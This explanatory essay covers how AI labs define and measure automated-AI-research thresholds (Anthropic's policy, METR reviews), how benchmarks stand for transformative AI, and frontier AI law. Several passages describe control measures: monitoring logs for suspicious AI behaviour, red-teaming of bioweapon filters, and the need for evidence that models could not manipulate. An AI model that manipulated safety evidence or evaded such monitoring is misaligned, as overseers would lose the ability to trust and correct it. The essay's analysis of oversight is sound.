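If computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner and need ever more labour to sustain the faster pace.

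In the same model, if AI doubled every researcher's output, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. The overall pace of progress would rise by about a fifth, which would raise the yearly gain in the policy's example from 9-fold to about 14-fold, far short of 81-fold. Anthropic could therefore remain well below its threshold even if all its staff were working twice as fast.

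These figures depend heavily on how important computing power is. If labour accounted for 70 percent of algorithmic progress instead of half, about five times as much labour would triple the rate of progress.

### From task suites to a staff survey

The task tests were the first evidence to stop being informative. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong quotes a reader of one Anthropic system card, who noted that models were scoring near the maximum on all the company's tests of AI research. The card also reported heavy users' estimates of how much the model multiplied their output. The median was two and the mean was above three. The reader suspected that these numbers were inflated.

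In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, again relying partly on its employees' judgment. It cited a small survey of how staff used the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey, especially if the argument rests on how few people said yes.

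METR also had a broader objection. It said Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which would also be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by then it had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the evidence it published did not establish this. METR also released an updated review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, but recommended that people read the original.

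Anthropic published more direct indicators in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks had risen 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much more research the extra code represented. Assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if he is right, a doubling of output is well below Cotra's four to nine times.

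By autumn the main public evidence was a trend in capabilities. Anthropic has an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, and can compare how fast its models improve on that scale in different periods. This comparison matches the wording of the threshold more closely than a survey or a count of code does. Like other composite scores, though, the index reflects only the abilities that its benchmarks measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of publicly available models, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

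### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to apply the July wording. It put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's successive statements. The private version, which METR saw, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

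In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

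The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The disagreement is about what to report and do when the evidence is consistent with either answer. Version 3.4 says that Anthropic will treat the threshold as met "if we determine" that it is, but doesn't say how confident the company must be. "Probably not" is a reasonable verdict for July if Anthropic needs positive proof of a crossing, but a plausible crossing is arguably enough if the threshold is an early warning, as METR calls it.

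The result also depends on what caused earlier speedups, because Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The threshold is double that baseline. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year until 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 24 in 2026, with three generations of models in 2025. If human researchers produced the 2025 speedup, the baseline is 15, the threshold is 30, and the company has not crossed it. If AI produced the speedup, the baseline is 10, the threshold is 20, and the company has crossed it. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup came from factors other than AI, though it believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

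The estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report described an internal model that appeared more powerful than anything Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If the estimate included only public models, a sceptic could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

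METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published alongside its review, found that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who did not work on the study and had not seen the redacted material, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She noted that her estimate of a tenfold increase in labour was close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but in May METR had warned against self-reports of this kind.

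Anthropic announced its decision in a filing for prospective investors. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on how fast its research was moving overall and on the models it expected to build, not on observations of the models it already had. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

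One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy reasonably allows a decision based on expectations, because benchmark trends reflect past research, and a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will act too late. However, a forecast gives outsiders less to check than a measurement does, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

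### What Anthropic redacted

In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it had access to data on training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of the speedup from AI, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redactions covered the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and the forecasts of how future models would perform.

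The November decision depends on the attribution and the forecasts. A reader can learn that capabilities on one index rose about twice as fast, but can't check why they did or whether the trend should continue.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This justification is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because the threshold exists on the grounds that faster AI research is dangerous, and a detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up theirs. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which redactions served which purpose. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added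 that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the dispute.

### What the finding obliges Anthropic to do

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. It also added more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

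Anthropic's own plans at this threshold are:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or by other AI systems
- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, including examination of the model's internal workings
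- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do collectively
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party

Crossing the threshold changed little for some of this work, because Anthropic had begun it long before November. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal for internal testing on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with outside participants' attempts to get past Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

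The industry recommendations would require much more. A developer would have to make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It would need controls that bind its most privileged employees, including the chief executive. It would also have to show that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative, using evidence that AI systems could not have manipulated.

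Anthropic promises only in certain circumstances to delay development until it meets a similar standard. One is that it has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Another is that it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong arguments for their own safety. Both conditions are hard to meet while several companies are close in capability and share little information.

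It is also unclear when Anthropic must get a full external review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as a model that crosses the research threshold. But the acceleration route describes the pace of a whole company's progress, and in November Anthropic based its decision on expected models while saying that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed. One could argue that the company has met the threshold without yet having any model to which the duty applies, and the policy doesn't resolve this. METR has already reviewed the relevant section of both Risk Reports, so the ambiguity matters mainly if Anthropic becomes less willing to allow such reviews.

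Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Under the policy, crossing the research threshold does not by itself require such a pause, but Anthropic may choose one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the steps Anthropic has taken towards his proposed principles for legislation as voluntary. A pause in general release also leaves the research loop largely unaffected, because Anthropic accelerates its research with the models it uses internally.

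### The same laboratory under three definitions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for the speed of research and the replacement of researchers, but their thresholds differ.

| Framework | Speed | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline pace, observed or expected | All of its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five in cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research scientist agent with superhuman ability |
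| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost |

If METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 applied to each company, Anthropic's threshold would fall in the middle of the range and OpenAI's well above it. Google DeepMind's would depend on the meaning of "substantially". A company could therefore use the same evidence to announce or deny that it had automated research to a dangerous degree.

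OpenAI's speed test also requires several months of sustained acceleration, so a false alarm is unlikely, but the alarm will probably come late. OpenAI compensates with a lower threshold, called High, for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic removed this kind of early threshold in February 2026. Google DeepMind's replacement test is ambiguous because "any team" could mean every team, or that automating one team with routine work is enough.

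### Choosing questions and judging results

A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and judges what the result means. The early task suites focused on the middle of this process, because a test needs a clear goal and a scorable answer. OpenAI's High threshold has a similar focus, since an engineering assistant mostly works on questions that someone else has chosen. The replacement tests at all three companies implicitly cover choosing questions and judging results, but none of the definitions includes a way to test for these abilities.

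The speed tests don't list research tasks. If progress doubles, it doesn't matter which parts of the work AI did. This is useful when nobody can write a good test of scientific judgment, but measuring progress also depends on what can be tested. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on *well-specified* tasks. If models improved more slowly at choosing questions, the index would overstate how fast they were approaching full automation.

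Suppose a researcher spends 70 percent of the time coding and running experiments, and 30 percent choosing questions and judging results. Even if AI reduced the first part to nothing, the researcher would do the same work only 3.3 times as fast (1 divided by 0.3). A tenfold speedup would require the unautomated work to have taken no more than a tenth of the original time. Either Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup is too high, or AI is also helping with much of the choosing and judging, or researchers have changed how they work, for example by running a hundred small experiments instead of thinking hard about which to run. These explanations have different implications for how soon people become unnecessary, and the evidence that could distinguish between them is largely redacted.

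In its biological assessments, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold for novel weapons partly because it lacked these skills. In AI research, the same weaknesses would keep a model from crossing the threshold by the substitution route but not by the acceleration route. The difference is defensible because the danger in AI research comes from its pace, and a laboratory can move fast while still relying on human judgment.

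None of the speed tests measures how quickly people can check the work. Anthropic warned in its filing that people might lose the ability to understand or control parts of its research. Whether that happens depends on how fast safety evaluation and oversight improve compared with capabilities. A laboratory that sped up capabilities by 50% and let its checking fall behind would stay below Anthropic's threshold, but it might be in more danger than one that crossed the threshold by doubling the pace of both.

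## Which tasks stand for transformative AI

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the pace of progress at one company, but many people want to know how close AI is to changing the whole economy. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Nobody can test for either directly, so researchers choose tasks to stand for them, and four prominent measures use very different tasks.

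| Measure | Builder | Tasks | What counts as success | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR | Mainly software tasks | Passing an automatic check | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 |
| GDPval | OpenAI | Office work from 44 occupations | An expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 paid freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% for Manus, October 2025 |
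| AGI score | Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten mental abilities | Matching a well-educated adult | 57% for GPT-5, October 2025 |

The last three scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. On GDPval, for example, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 less than three months after the first results.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The original version of this measure, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps from a programmer's day that take at most 30 seconds, 97 were longer software tasks, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The researchers estimated the time themselves for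 21 of them.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, because when t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5.

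Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve predicts success on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks. For someone who needs the model to succeed 80 percent of the time, its horizon is therefore 12 minutes. Real models show a similar drop, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

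On this scale, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

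### Changing the tasks, or the people

A model's horizon depends on the kind of work being tested. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks from several fields. Models did about as well at competition mathematics and science questions as at software, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only one to three minutes when clicking through websites.

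The measured speed of progress can also depend on the tasks. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's own tasks, but about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software projects. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for the easier tasks, which would make the trend look steeper than it was.

The choice of which humans to time matters as much. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour might thus count as a task of two and a half to nine hours. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For engineers who know their own code well, AI should therefore replace much less of their time than the headline time horizon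 suggests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this complaint, using data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI. He finds that, at 80 percent success, horizons estimated from METR's work are 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the horizon inside Google. Naam derives the METR-based estimates from another capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Differences in the people and the tasks probably explain some of the rest. But gaps this large are a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to AI.

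METR has tried to make its tasks less tidy. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a changing environment. They found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

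### Paid work as the standard

To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers took the nine industries that each contribute over 5 percent of US gross domestic product, then chose the occupations that contribute most to total wages in those industries, according to the Marketing AI Institute. They kept only occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work. According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), the tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Department of Labor lists for the 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and graders compared the model's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

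Wages determine which occupations are included, but not their weight in the overall score. The published comparison used 220 tasks, five from each occupation, so large and small occupations count equally. Equal weighting affects the overall score because results vary widely between occupations. Gizmodo reported that Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat professionals on 81 percent of tasks for counter and rental clerks, 17 percent for industrial engineers and 2 percent for audio and video technicians. The clerks and technicians average about 42 percent when weighted equally. If OpenAI weighted by headcount and there were nine clerks for every technician, the average would be 73 percent.

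The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance work that clients had already bought. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 240 finished projects in fields such as animation, architecture, video and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost roughly $630. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

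The results for OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were published about a month apart. Both measure economically valuable computer work, but the best model on GDPval equalled professionals nearly half the time, while the best on the Remote Labor Index almost always failed. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer, many involve images or sound, and a client has to be willing to accept the whole product. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary documents. OpenAI conceded that real tasks are rarely "clearly defined with a prompt and reference files", according to Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*. Neither collection is a representative sample of the economy. GDPval is more useful for judging how widely AI might help in offices, and the Remote Labor Index for judging which whole jobs a customer could give to a machine.

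With newer models, doing a well-specified task is still different from doing a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The test covers only one unusual employer, but an employer is well placed to judge whether work is good enough.

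### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to the economy. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which mental skills vary together in people. The ten abilities, each counting for 10 percent of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

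Because the ten abilities have equal weight, a system needs breadth to score well. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. The weight each area gets still depends on how the mind is divided into abilities. Memory makes up three of the ten, and GPT-5 earned only 8 of those 30 points. If memory had counted as one ability out of eight, the same performance would have earned GPT-5 about 65 percent.

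The total can also hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI could reach 90 percent while being unable to remember anything new. They advise readers to look at the ten scores separately. That is sensible, but the definition appeals to people who want to say how far away AGI is because it gives them a single percentage.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $2,000 for a 40-hour week made up of ten tasks. A model can do eight of them, such as entering invoices and chasing late payments. Those eight take the bookkeeper 16 hours, and the employer could buy them separately for $500. The other two, planning the firm's finances and dealing with tax inspectors, take 24 hours and account for the remaining $1,500.

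| Weight | What the model does | Share of the job automated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Hours | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Pay | $500 of $2,000 | 25% |

All three figures are correct. The count measures how many kinds of work the model can do, which might interest somebody designing a training course. The hours measure how much of the bookkeeper's week the model could free, and the pay measures how much of the wage bill it could affect. Even 25 percent overstates the savings if somebody has to check the invoices, and the price of the eight tasks will probably fall once a machine can do them.

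A headline such as "AI can do 80 percent of bookkeeping" usually omits how the tasks were weighted. GDPval's score counts tasks. The Remote Labor Index's main score counts projects, though it also reports the dollar value of completed projects. METR uses hours to rank tasks by difficulty, but a longer task doesn't count for more in the fit. METR does reduce the weight of tasks that come from a large family of similar ones, dividing each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so nine similar tasks together count three times as much as a single unrelated task.

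Suppose the bookkeeper also spends 20 hours a week looking after her father, which no model can do. If that counts as an eleventh task, the automated share falls to 73 percent of her tasks and 27 percent of her hours. It stays at 25 percent of her pay, because nobody pays her for the care.

### Work that the measures leave out

The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, equal to two billion people working eight-hour days. The Remote Labor Index can't include work that nobody buys, and GDPval also leaves it out because it selects by wages. An AI that greatly eased the care of old people at home would change more lives than one that drafted better sales reports, but these measures would hardly register it.

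The four scores also leave out most physical work. A robot that could cook, clean and build houses might change the economy more than any earlier machine without raising any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded physical skill from the AGI score because they wanted to define intelligence. That is reasonable, but a definition of intelligence is a weak basis for forecasting economic change.

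Selecting tasks by US output leaves out much of the world's work. Farming contributes about 1 percent of US GDP, far below GDPval's 5 percent cut-off, but it employs more than half of all workers in low-income countries. Weighting tasks by pay also gives an accountant's work in Nairobi less importance than the same work in New York.

Tasks without a clear right answer are missing instead because they are hard to grade. Developers need a reliable automatic way to tell good work from bad to train a model by trial and reward, and the same check makes a task easy to grade. Benchmarks are therefore likely to contain tasks similar to those on which developers can most easily improve their models. There is no such check for choosing a research question or settling a family dispute. Scores on checkable tasks may rise quickly without equal progress elsewhere, which makes METR's unflattering results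 on judgment especially useful.

### The builders' reasons and the critics

The benchmark designers had good reasons for their choices. METR complains that existing benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks, and that designers pick problems current models fail. Models then master these problems so quickly that nobody can use them to compare GPT-2 with a model released six years later. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans gives a common unit for both models. OpenAI wanted evidence about real work, and Tejal Patwardhan, who led its GDPval benchmark, told Axios for *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that GDPval was a key way to measure progress towards AGI. A test that included care, farming and friendship might be closer to human life, but graders would often disagree about the result.

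The best-known criticism predates all four measures. In 2021 Raji and colleagues compared general AI benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. They argued that a finite collection of tasks always reflects its collectors' choices and can't show that a system has a general ability. They criticized researchers for treating ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests, as measures of progress in vision and language as a whole. They recommended testing systems for particular uses instead.

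Later critics have examined how well benchmarks support narrower claims. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers say it does. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests when comparing models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

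In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

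The trend is therefore better supported than any particular model's level, at least for the software tasks in METR's suite, but anyone who wants to declare that AI has reached a certain point needs a level. Raji and colleagues' objection still applies to both when someone uses them to predict the whole economy.

### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets the "most" threshold depends on whether work is measured by tasks, hours or pay. The bookkeeper's model can do most of the tasks, but those tasks don't account for most of the hours or most of the pay.

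The definition of AGI once mattered for a very large contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, because reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

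A profit test is easier to apply than the charter, but it doesn't measure capability. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising on a fairly limited product, while a system that outperformed nearly everyone might earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The test also leaves out benefits that users receive for free.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the companies had agreed to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

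They dropped the dependence on AGI two months later. Under the terms of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the published terms support this, since they set fixed dates and don't mention AGI. The two companies had strong incentives to define AGI, with billions of dollars depending on it, but eventually found it simpler to use fixed dates.

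### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a new use for a general measure of ability, as a limit on development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The test uses text that the model has not seen in training, divided into tokens (short chunks, often a word or part of one). The usual form is the logarithm of perplexity:

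L = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, L is 0.69 in natural logarithms and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when L reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". The main argument for the metric is that every task set has gaps, while developers might see from a general measure that a model is about to become more capable in ways nobody has listed. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements,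 and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) can surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal has no number for the first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying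 there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first proposal, although developers can't yet comply with it or break it.

Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, unlike the compute thresholds in current law. The data OpenAI released cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that L fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

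But the metric covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

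Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total L of 1.4. A model that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.7 per token, while one that splits it into three averages 0.47 and seems much closer to the limit. Developers could fix this by dividing by characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which makes software central to the measurement again, even though the test contains no tasks in the usual sense.

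Perplexity seems least suited to expressing a limit *relative to people*. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it could do very little of a bookkeeper's job. To measure how far a model exceeds people in ways that matter, OpenAI would need the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, and somebody would have to choose the tasks for those.

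## Which harms the law counts

OpenAI's proposed limits would bind only the developers that agreed to them, but California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to assess specific dangers. Each law uses training compute, sometimes combined with revenue, to determine which developers it covers, and a list or definition of harms to determine what they have to look for.

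A wrong compute figure makes the law miss a dangerous developer, whereas a list of harms that is too short lets every developer obey the law and overlook the same danger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have held up legislation in the past.

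### Who has to comply

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a framework.

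The EU's AI Act has no revenue condition. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line as posing systemic risk, for example because it has a great many users.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
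|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| Revenue | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million for the main duties | No condition |
| Harms to assess | Three kinds of model conduct, above a set number of casualties or dollars | The same | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
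| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California could collect that much only by proving 600 separate violations.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 requires large developers to manage "catastrophic risk", and a risk has to meet four conditions to qualify.

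1. It is foreseeable and material, and the developer's model would materially contribute to the harm.
2. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
3. The harm arises from a single incident.
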